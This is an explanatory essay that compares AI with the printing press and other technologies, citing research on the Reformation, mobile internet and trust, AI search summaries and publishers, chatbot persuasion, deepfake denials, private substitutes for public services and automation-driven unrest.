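Historians have long argued over whether the Reformation would have succeeded without the press. The economist Jared Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested this by examining whether European cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. A simple comparison suggests that they were slightly less likely, but it doesn't account for two other differences. Cities with presses tended to be larger, and the Church, as a major customer, attracted printers to places where it was strong.

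Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were mostly Gutenberg's assistants and partners, who kept the method of casting type secret, so presses spread outwards from Mainz and nearby cities were more likely to get one early. Distance from Mainz should not otherwise have affected a city's religion, once the analysis adjusted for region and for distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich. The table shows estimates from Rubin's 2012 draft of how much more likely a city with an early press was to be Protestant.

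| Year | Adjusted for city characteristics | Also using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear difference | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The published article estimates the effect in 1600 at 29 points or more. The evidence that the press helped is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain because one method's estimates are several times as large as the other's. Rubin thinks the Church's influence in printing cities pulls the lower estimates down. With another statistical method, the effect in 1600 disappears.

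The printing press alone was not enough to make a place Protestant. Venice was one of Europe's greatest printing centres and stayed Catholic. In *Adopting a New Religion*, Cantoni (2012) found that a German territory was more likely to turn Protestant if a strong neighbour had already done so, because this made it less risky to defy the emperor. He concludes that local lords' calculations mattered more than access to the new ideas. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall doubt that the German experience of printing applies to other countries.

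In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied printing in European cities between 1454 and 1600. For German-speaking cities, they used the wording of books' long titles to classify religious works as Protestant or Catholic. In their summary for the LSE, they report that Protestant ideas spread most where several printers had been competing just before 1517. Those cities were also more likely to pass laws that reformed schooling and welfare.

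To test whether cities with several printers were simply more open to new ideas, Dittmar and Seabold looked at printers' deaths, which changed the amount of competition for reasons unconnected with religion. They found the same pattern. Competition also made books cheaper, with each additional printer in a city cutting prices by 25%. Overall, prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century, or about 90% over a hundred years. Printers who could not profit much from price alone had to offer something different, such as Luther's works, which were new and popular.

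### What replaced the Church's authority

The Catholic Church collapsed as a public authority in much of northern Europe within a few decades. It kept its authority in most of the south, reformed itself and still exists. Local politics shaped what replaced it in Protestant areas more than printing did.

*Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) describes a bargain before the Reformation in which the Church gave rulers legitimacy in exchange for land, tax exemptions and some political power. When Protestant reformers offered legitimacy in return for less, rulers gained bargaining power. They closed monasteries and seized monastic wealth. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly became administrators instead of priests, and construction shifted from churches to palaces and government offices.

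Richer rulers did not necessarily provide better services. In *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2020) studied laws that some Protestant cities passed to create public schools, expand welfare and prevent corruption. Popular movements pushed for these laws, usually without support from local elites. Cities that passed them trained and attracted more educated people and had grown larger by 1800, while Protestantism alone made no such difference. Plagues in the early 1500s weakened local elites and made the laws more likely, which Dittmar and Meisenzahl used to argue that the laws caused the growth.

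The press therefore helped break a monopoly on religious truth, but it did not determine what came next. Religious conflict contributed to wars that continued until 1648, more than 130 years after Luther's theses. The last of them, the Thirty Years' War, killed millions of people.

### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Smartphones with fast mobile internet offer a more recent test with much better data. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of third-generation (3G) mobile coverage from 2008 to 2017. 3G was the first mobile network on which people could browse the web freely and share videos.

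Coverage reached some regions earlier than others, so the researchers compared changes in opinion between regions, adjusting for incomes, unemployment and other differences. They also compared regions with different amounts of lightning, which damages equipment and so slows the spread of networks, but has no obvious connection with opinions about the government. With both methods, they found that confidence fell as coverage grew. In an average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6 points.

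Confidence fell only where governments did not censor the internet. Among those countries, it fell more where the state controlled traditional media, so phones were probably giving people news they could not get elsewhere. Guriev and colleagues also compared perceptions of corruption with corruption that had come to light, including through the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Real scandals raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government.

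These results suggest that people lost trust partly because they learned the truth. The researchers found no effect on confidence in the local police, whose work people can see without the internet. A government that hides corruption may be trusted more than it deserves, and losing that trust can be the first step towards reform. Trust surveys alone cannot show whether people lost trust because they learned the truth or because they believed false rumours.

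In 33 European democracies, the decade's growth in 3G cut governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 points, and only populist parties gained. Better information does not fully explain this, because other opposition parties should also have benefited if voters had simply learned that their government was corrupt. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories contributed, although they describe how such stories spread through WhatsApp in Brazil's 2018 election.

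### AI summaries and the income of news organisations

Newspapers had already lost much of their income to the internet before generative AI. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2024) studied the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, across the United States. When Craigslist arrived, newspapers that had depended on classified advertisements cut staff, especially editors who covered politics. They then published less political news, and more extreme candidates did better in elections to Congress. A source that loses income can therefore become less able to inform people, even if nobody challenges what it reports.

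AI search summaries could do similar damage. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which answer a question above the usual links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested their effect on more than 1,000 people who installed a browser extension that, at random, either removed the summaries or left Google unchanged for two weeks. In an article for ProMarket, they report that when a summary appeared, it cut clicks on unpaid links by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. Publishers therefore lost visitors, but in a later abstract Agarwal reports no effect on clicks on Google's advertisements. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that people were no more satisfied with searches that included the summaries.

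*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. The experiment found a similar drop, but only for searches where a summary appeared. If summaries appeared on half of all searches, and those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, total clicks would fall by about 20%. Google was also already showing summaries in July 2025. Something else must have contributed, perhaps people asking chatbots instead of searching, or changes in how Google ranks pages.

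Other figures are equally hard to interpret. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, show visits to top American news sites falling from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but there was a presidential election in November 2024. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that after May 2024 publishers also lost visitors who came to their sites directly, which search summaries cannot easily explain. The effect also varies between websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) finds that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's search traffic, and contrasts this with a study in which activity on the discussion site Reddit increased.

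Some publishers have already made cuts. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, although AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those years. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the loss of search traffic. Large publishers can partly replace the lost income with subscriptions and payments from AI companies. Small local newspapers have less to sell, and they may employ the only reporters who regularly cover local courts and councils. AI summaries cannot replace this coverage because they depend on someone reporting the facts first.

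### Can chatbots change people's minds?

Chatbots can shift political opinions in experiments. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points.

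The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign that only wants to win would therefore have a reason to accept more errors, which could undermine shared facts.

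In 2024 Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested one feared technique, using GPT-4 to tailor political messages to each reader's characteristics, and found the messages persuasive but no more so than untailored ones. People in experiments also have to read the message or talk to the chatbot, whereas most voters avoid political arguments if they can. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but they found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand. That would make AI a somewhat cheaper campaign tool, though the models have improved since.

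The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which addressed those particular reasons, reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The result is striking because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs hardly responded to evidence.

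However, Costello and other colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. When they instructed the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Chatbots' effect on shared beliefs may therefore depend largely on the instructions their operators give them, which users usually cannot see.

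### When real evidence looks fake

AI can also weaken a source without persuading anyone of anything false. Once people know that evidence can be faked, liars can more easily dismiss real evidence, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend." In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk about self-driving might be deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries). The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions about the recordings under oath. Voters can't compel testimony when a politician dismisses real evidence, as Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally.

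Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work in *The Liar's Dividend*, published online in 2024. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned about real political scandals, and some also saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support among people who had only read about the scandal, but little among those who had watched a video of it. It did not reduce general trust in the media. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so denials may now work better against video.

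Warnings about deepfakes may further reduce trust in real recordings. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that people who received such a warning were more likely to disbelieve real political videos, and no better at telling real ones from fakes. A more useful remedy would let people check a particular recording, for example through a digital signature that the camera adds. But many authentic recordings will lack a signature, and a liar could claim that this proves they are fake.

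### Is AI like the printing press?

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation takes as his "null hypothesis" that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. He points out that the press was also "a mere information technology", yet it led to civil wars and uprisings before it helped to consolidate the modern state. He expects AI to change how difficult and expensive it is to find information, bargain and monitor people much more than the internet did, and so to disrupt the institutions that developed under the old conditions.

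As with the printing press, a large fall in costs can help outsiders, and AI is arguably the bigger change in this respect. The press made text cheap to copy, but somebody still had to write it. A language model can write a page for less than a cent, translate it and reply to each reader who objects. Book prices took about a century to fall by 90%, whereas AI has cut the cost of a plausible article or photograph by more than that in a few years.

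When ChatGPT was released in 2022, readers already had more to read than they could get through, whereas readers at the start of the Reformation in 1517 had few alternatives to what the Church told them. AI-generated text adds to this glut, so its effect depends on whether anyone sees it. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new online articles, but that these rarely appeared high in search results. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 pieces of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes that spread widely during the 2024 British general election, and no sign that they changed the result. Both findings may already be out of date.

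The comparison with printing also leaves out who controls the technology. Hundreds of independent printers worked in scattered cities that no single ruler controlled, and Dittmar and Seabold's results suggest that competition among them was essential to the spread of Protestant ideas. A few companies, however, run the most widely used AI models and the main search engine. This may make it harder for rebellion to spread and give those companies unusual influence over what people believe. Models that anyone can download and run would weaken that control and make the comparison more apt.

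Political change can free a medium as well as result from it. Hammond draws a parallel with the English Civil War in the first part of the Foundation for American Innovation series. But the surge in English pamphlets came after Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a court that had enforced censorship, in 1641. The king's authority was already breaking down, so the press cannot have been the only cause of the war. Hammond recognises that a state can resist a new medium. In the second part of the series, he describes how China's leaders studied the Arab uprisings that began in 2010 and tightened their control of the internet. This fits the finding that 3G did not reduce confidence in governments that censored the internet.

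Hammond predicted that in 2024–27 the vast majority of online content would become synthetic, shared narratives would break down, and news organisations and Hollywood would lead a backlash against AI. The backlash has happened, with lawsuits by The New York Times and several film studios against AI companies. Graphite's estimate falls short of a vast majority, and average trust in institutions across the OECD was stable until at least late 2025. The forecast about shared narratives is hard to check because Hammond gives no measure of a breakdown. His larger hypothesis could still prove right long after 2027, since about 67 years passed between Gutenberg's first press and Luther's theses.

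## Private services that replace slow public ones

Hammond compares AI with the printing press as part of a broader theory about why large public institutions exist. He thinks AI will change the costs that make these institutions worthwhile, and that people will leave slow public services for faster private ones. The outcome depends largely on whether governments can use AI to improve too.

### Hammond's argument

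In the second part of his series for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond starts with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. A company could hire a contractor for every task, but it would have to find the contractors, agree terms and check their work. Where these "transaction costs" are high, it is cheaper to employ staff and supervise them. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A factory's neighbours could bargain with its owner over the smoke, but with thousands of neighbours, it is easier for a government to tax the pollution.

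AI could make all of this easier. A software agent could find a supplier, negotiate a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. Private arrangements that used to be too much trouble would become practical. In the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond imagines AI judges who settle commercial disputes in an afternoon, insurers who vouch for the safety of food, and neighbourhoods that run their own surveillance.

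He expects firms to adopt AI much faster than governments, which are slowed by old procedures, procurement rules and public-sector unions. American law would also push the most intrusive monitoring into private hands. Even if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the constitution would protect a suspect from being forced to take the test. An employer, however, could secretly analyse a worker's face, and a law against this would be hard to enforce.

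As private services improve, more people leave the public ones, and slower governments either break up or shrink to a few core tasks. Hammond calls this outcome "techno-feudalist" because companies would provide security and other public goods on their own premises, much as airports and casinos do now. He sees an advantage in companies not having to respect people's rights in the way governments must, but that could be the main drawback for someone who loses a case before a private judge.

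Hammond presents all this as the default if the US government barely adapts. But Coase's theory does not by itself predict a smaller state. AI makes bargaining easier, which favours contracts, but it also makes monitoring easier, which favours large organisations because managers can supervise more people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can record knowledge that only people on the spot used to have, and help decision-makers process far more of it. This weakens Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never know enough, so control might become more centralised.

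### Two ways out of the narrow corridor

Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager but came to think that freedom depends on capable government. He draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor between despotism and disorder, where state and society keep each other in check. He contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but Switzerland combines local autonomy with the rule of law, while Afghanistan's weak state left room for the Taliban to impose order.

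Bullock, Hammond and colleagues explain why the corridor is narrow. State and society both keep trying to gain power, so they must constantly renegotiate the balance between them. The right balance also depends on a country's history, which makes it hard to copy another country's institutions. New technology can upset the balance from outside.

AI could push a country towards despotism by making people's behaviour easier to monitor and rules cheaper to enforce. Bullock and colleagues note that police usually tolerate drivers who roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Tesla's self-driving software learned this habit from human drivers, which led to a recall in 2022. If governments enforced every law as strictly, rules that are bearable only because officials use discretion could become oppressive. Replacing many officials with one central system would also leave decisions to fewer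 people.

AI could push a country towards disorder if private groups adopt it before the government does. People could use it to hide money in complex financial structures or create fake identities. Even without deception, billions of software agents could generate more activity than regulators can follow.

A country might move toward both exits of the corridor at once. Its tax agency could see every payment a waiter receives and still lose track of a billionaire's partnerships. The corridor is therefore useful for describing shifts in power but poor for forecasting them, since almost any shift can be read as movement toward one exit or the other. Forecasting them requires evidence about who adopts AI faster and what they gain from it.

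### Why departures can speed decline

In the 1960s the economist Albert Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways served their customers badly despite strong competition from lorries. The railways were losing business even in groundnuts, a bulky cargo that had to travel some 800 miles from the north to the ports. Economists would normally expect such competition to force the railways to improve.

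In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman explained why competition from lorries did not improve the railways. Unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on a business that needs the revenue, but the railways could count on the treasury to cover their losses. Complaints might have worked better, but the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to lorries. Hirschman therefore concluded that the railways might have served people better as a monopoly.

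AI could have a similar effect on public services. A company that settles its disputes through a private AI judge has less reason to lobby for faster courts. Parents who would have campaigned to improve the local school may leave for the AI tutors that Hammond predicts. Those who remain are likely to have less money and influence. Exit can also damage a whole state. *Exiting From The State in Nigeria* describes how people's withdrawal of support worsened the country's long crisis of legitimacy.

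However, people who use a private service still vote and pay taxes, and some will keep demanding better public ones. In one experiment on public services, the number of alternatives available did not affect how readily people complained. When users leave, the public service also has less work. If commercial disputes moved to private judges and the courts kept their budget, the remaining cases would move faster. Hirschman's mechanism is therefore most dangerous where funding falls as users leave, or where the public service was bad for reasons other than overload.

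### New York's taxis

Hammond describes ride-sharing as a small-scale example of his theory. Apps such as Uber made it easy to find a driver and used ratings to serve some of the purposes of licensing. He writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms.

Official data show a slower fall. The table's figures for 2017 and 2019 come from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2020 TLC Factbook* (2020). Those for 2025 use the totals Hines (2026) gave the city council in *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines*.

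| Share of trips | 2017 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Lyft and similar apps | 50% | 69% | 76% |
| Yellow and green taxis | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| Other hired cars | 11% | 6% | 9% |

In New York City, taxis still made a quarter of for-hire trips in 2019, eight years after Uber arrived. Taxi trips rose by 16% between 2024 and 2025, but only to 57% of their 2019 level. Ride-hailing apps also attracted new customers. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City* reports that easier booking doubled overall demand between 2015 and 2019, while demand for conventional taxis halved.

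The city's own attempt to improve taxi service fared worse. In 2012 it created green taxis because yellow ones picked up nearly all their passengers in Manhattan or at the airports. Green taxi trips fell from a peak of 57,637 a day in May 2015 to 1,304 a day in February 2026, according to the Staten Islander's *NYC Cab Drivers Who Bought Green Taxis See Fewest Drivers Ever* (2026).

Hammond's claim about who controls the market is weaker. A 2018 law let the commission limit the number of for-hire cars for the first time, and since 2019 it has set minimum pay for app drivers. The commission also collects detailed data on app trips. "It used to be the apps had all the information, and we didn't," its acting commissioner Bill Heinzen said in FOX 5 New York's *A look at the impact ride-sharing has had on NYC's taxis*. By February 2026, new for-hire licences were available only for wheelchair-accessible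 cars, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *License Pause Report* (2026). The commission also requires the big apps to send 25% of their trips in 2026 to electric or accessible cars, and Hines reported that they had reached 22.7%.

The public regulator therefore expanded its authority, although it shares control with the companies. It sets taxi fares, but the apps set their own prices and decide which driver gets which passenger. The regulator did not gain power over the number of cars until seven years after Uber arrived. By then, the market value of a medallion, the permit a yellow taxi needs, had fallen steeply from a peak of more than $1 million. Many owners had borrowed heavily to buy medallions, and the city later had to fund debt relief.

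Taxis are an imperfect test of whether people will abandon public services, because New York's taxi passengers moved from one private service to another. The case mainly shows how a regulator can recover after new technology makes its rules outdated. Private replacements can also disappear. Truth on the Market's *No Free Ride* (2026) reports that Uber has withdrawn from Nigeria and Uganda. A public service with a legal duty to operate could not simply withdraw.

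### How railways helped the US government grow

An older technology that reduced transaction costs made the state larger. In the early 1800s, politicians in Washington could barely supervise officials elsewhere. Inspectors typically visited each federal land office once a year, which left plenty of time for fraud. Politicians therefore hired people they trusted, often through friends and party connections, but the number of such people was limited.

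In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) tested whether railways changed this. They digitised the government's staff lists from 1817 to 1905 and calculated how long it took to travel from Washington to each county. Railways also bring economic growth, which gives a government more to tax. To separate that effect from the effect of faster travel, they compared counties that had similar railway construction and similar access to markets, but different changes in travel time to Washington. Between 1840 and 1850, for example, travel time fell by 20% for Medina County in Ohio and by 4% for Adams County, although neither county gained any track and their access to markets improved equally.

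Shorter journeys made a county more likely to have federal staff. If travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, about 24% fewer counties would have had federal staff by the early 1900s. Travel times to New York, Chicago and other large cities had no such effect, so better connections to big cities in general probably don't explain the result.

Several details suggest that easier monitoring was part of the reason. The effect came mainly from tax-collecting bureaus, where corruption was a particular risk. In counties that became quicker to reach, staff turnover was also lower and fewer colleagues shared a surname, which suggests that officials relied less on personal ties. Mastrorocco and Teso acknowledge that easier communication may also have helped Washington solve problems for local offices. An earlier version of the study found similar results for the telegraph, according to Kellogg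 Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024). Railways and telegraphs were only part of the cause, because the Civil War and the need to repay its debts also enlarged the government.

This is good evidence that a technology can strengthen the state even when private companies develop it first, as they did with most American railways. But the benefit took decades. The share of counties with federal staff stayed at about 15% until 1859, some 30 years after the first railways, and then began to rise.

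Hammond cites this research and accepts that AI could give officials a much clearer view of society. He still expects liberal governments to lose ground, because constitutions limit them and private organisations adopt AI faster. His forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly governments adopt AI and whether it helps them.

### What governments have gained from AI so far

The evidence on whether government adopts AI more slowly than business is mixed. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. In the same year, Eurostat found that 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used it. Among large firms, which are a fairer comparison for government bodies, the figure was 30%. The surveys covered different countries and used different definitions, but nothing in them suggests that government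 was far behind. By 2025 Eurostat's figures had risen to 20% of all such firms and 55% of large ones.

These surveys count an organisation that uses AI once a month the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI. The US government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in 2023, but Bullock and colleagues found that most helped staff collect, simplify or analyse data. They found no AI agents that completed varied and complex tasks on their own.

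Schmitz and colleagues found in 2026 that only a quarter of flooded services had responded with AI tools of their own, which gives Hammond more support. More services may do so as the pressure grows. Weiss and Lindop (2025), in *Leviathan meets the singularity*, observe that public bodies have tended to adopt technology out of necessity, as when the pandemic pushed British courts towards electronic files.

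Trials of AI in government have mostly measured time savings by asking the people who used it. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. The officials reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a smaller trial in Pennsylvania, state employees reported saving 95 minutes on the days they used ChatGPT. Such estimates can be wrong. METR found that programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

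Britain's Department for Business and Trade also observed its staff doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it. They also made presentation slides faster, but the slides were worse, and their spreadsheet analysis was slower and less accurate. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. In an early 2024 trial, Australia's financial regulator had people score summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry without knowing which were AI-written. The AI's summaries scored 47% and the staff's scored 81%.

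AI has improved so much since these trials that their findings on quality are out of date. The Australian regulator, for example, used a model from 2023. Whether the time saved leads to better services still depends on how an organisation uses it. A more accurate model would not have helped the tax department much, because it was slow to act on fraud warnings that were correct.

Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. If governments use the time well, even a saving this small could sharply cut delays at an office near capacity. None of these trials measured whether delays fell.

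### Hammond's forecasts for 2032–35

Hammond expects American institutions to start breaking down between 2032 and 2035. He predicts that AI-assisted lawsuits will overwhelm the courts, which will sort cases by type and push many civil disputes into private arbitration. Regulators will be unable to keep up with the economy, and some will receive so many requests that they effectively stop working. He also expects tax audits to collapse because AI accountants will make everyone's affairs more complicated.

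By late 2026 his prediction of pressure on the courts had partly come true, years before the dates he gave. American and German courts were receiving more or longer filings, probably in part because of AI. These filings had not overwhelmed the courts, though the courts could still fail later.

Private AI arbitration has begun on a small scale. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews its decisions. Private arbitrators can take work away from the courts but cannot easily replace them, because if the loser refuses to pay, the winner still has to ask a public court to enforce the award.

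The forecast about tax audits will be hard to test, because audit rates had already fallen sharply before generative AI. According to the Government Accountability Office, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 0.9% of individual tax returns for 2010 and 0.25% for 2019, as its funding and staff shrank. The IRS also lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025 under the Trump administration's cuts. A further fall in audits would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect unless it was concentrated among people whose affairs AI had made more complicated.

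AI could also help the Internal Revenue Service catch more of the tax evasion that Hammond had expected it to miss. Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, note that the agency audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich, which now take skilled staff a long time.

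## Job loss, blocked careers and political unrest

Institutions can also fail because people turn against them. Many writers fear that AI will cause this by taking away jobs and careers faster than governments can respond. People have had similar fears about machines since the Industrial Revolution, so there is much history to test the idea against.

### From lost work to a failed institution

The argument has four steps. First, machines take over work, and people lose income or status. Second, those people blame the government or the political system. Third, they organise, which requires leaders, money and a way to coordinate. Fourth, the state cannot contain the pressure by paying compensation, changing its rules or using force.

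Any step between job loss and institutional collapse can fail to happen. Displaced workers may find other jobs, or they may blame immigrants, foreign trade or themselves. They may be too scattered or too poor to act together. If they do organise protests, the government may concede their main demand or send in troops. The share of American workers in farm jobs fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000. Farmers protested during this decline, but most of their children moved into other work.

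If each link had a 50% chance of forming once the previous one had formed, the whole chain would form only about 6% of the time. These odds are invented, and a very large loss of work would make every later link more likely. But the example shows why evidence that machines cause riots is not enough to conclude that they bring down institutions.

### The Swing riots

In the early 1800s, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent rioted, and the unrest spread to 45 counties. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. The riots took their name from "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters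 to farmers.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

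Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways, and farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers were less likely to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–32, although they had not had more unrest before. By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler analysis.

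The higher figure is too large to take literally. It would mean that the roughly 600 recorded machines caused more than 3,800 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. The two methods disagree partly because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. There is good evidence that machines were an important cause of the riots, but their exact effect is uncertain.

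Near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, the association between machines and riots was a third as strong as elsewhere. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the tension in 1830.

The army put down the riots easily. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19 and transported hundreds to Australia. But the riots helped bring about reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the unrest were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to growing towns and the vote to more middle-class men.

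English institutions therefore reformed and did not collapse, but the rioters gained little from the reforms. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884, and an 1834 law made poor relief harsher. The riots may have slowed mechanisation, though. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas affected by the riots adopted less technology and produced fewer patents for decades, but this finding is not in the published article's abstract.

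In the American Economic Association's summary of the study, Voth argues that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. England already had poor relief in 1830, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to measure how discontent with it affected the riots.

### The Roman land question

The late Roman Republic may seem a more alarming precedent, because its political system did collapse. The ancient account comes mainly from Appian and Plutarch, who wrote more than two centuries after the crisis began. They say that rich Romans took over public land in Italy and worked it with slaves, whom the army did not conscript, while small farmers served on long campaigns and lost their farms. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus passed a law to limit holdings of public land and give the surplus to the poor. A group of senators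 and their followers beat him to death, along with several hundred of his supporters.

Over the following century, generals recruited landless men who relied on them for a farm when they left the army. Some of these generals marched on Rome, and after several civil wars Augustus became sole ruler. This reading suggests a parallel with AI because it attributes the Republic's fall to a cheap substitute for free labour.

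The historian Nathan Rosenstein disputed the first part of the story in *Rome at War* (2004). He argued that Roman men usually married at around 30, so the army mostly took unmarried sons whose families could spare them. Deaths in war also left more land for the survivors. In his view, farmers ran short of land because the population was growing and families kept dividing their farms among several heirs, not because slaves had replaced free farmers. Luuk de Ligt has also argued that the number of citizens was growing.

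The surviving figures fit either view. Roman censuses counted about 337,000 citizens in 164 BC and 318,000 in 136 BC, which looks like the decline Appian described. But the count reached about 395,000 by 125 BC, and births cannot explain such a fast rise. The earlier censuses probably missed men who were avoiding conscription. Archaeologists have found that small farms survived in many parts of Italy, though the remains are hard to date precisely. Slaves did work large estates, especially near Rome and the coast, so the ancient account may be true of some regions.

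If Rosenstein is right, the poor had a real grievance, but its cause had little in common with automation. The case is more useful as evidence of how a state can mishandle a grievance. Roman senators killed a reformer and later his brother Gaius, and violence became a normal way to settle political disputes. In 1832, by contrast, the British Parliament gave way to a reform movement after months of crisis.

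### Elite overproduction and the stress index

The Swing rioters were poor and had few powerful allies. Peter Turchin, a population biologist who turned to history, thinks the most dangerous unrest also needs frustrated members of the elite. He uses the term "elite overproduction" to mean that more people are qualified for high positions than there are positions. Some of those who miss out use their education and contacts to lead the discontented poor against the people in power.

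Turchin measures the danger with a political stress index, which he adapted from the sociologist Jack Goldstone:

stress = popular distress × elite competition × state fiscal distress

In Turchin's version for the United States, popular distress rises when wages lag behind economic output per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite competition rises when there are more members of the elite for each position, or when their incomes fall. State fiscal distress combines public debt with distrust of the government.

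Turchin multiplies the three parts, so the index rises fast when they rise together. The table compares the index with an average of the parts when some of them rise by half from a starting value of 1.

| Parts that rise by half | Index if multiplied | Index if averaged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Two | 2.25 | 1.3 |
| All three | 3.4 | 1.5 |

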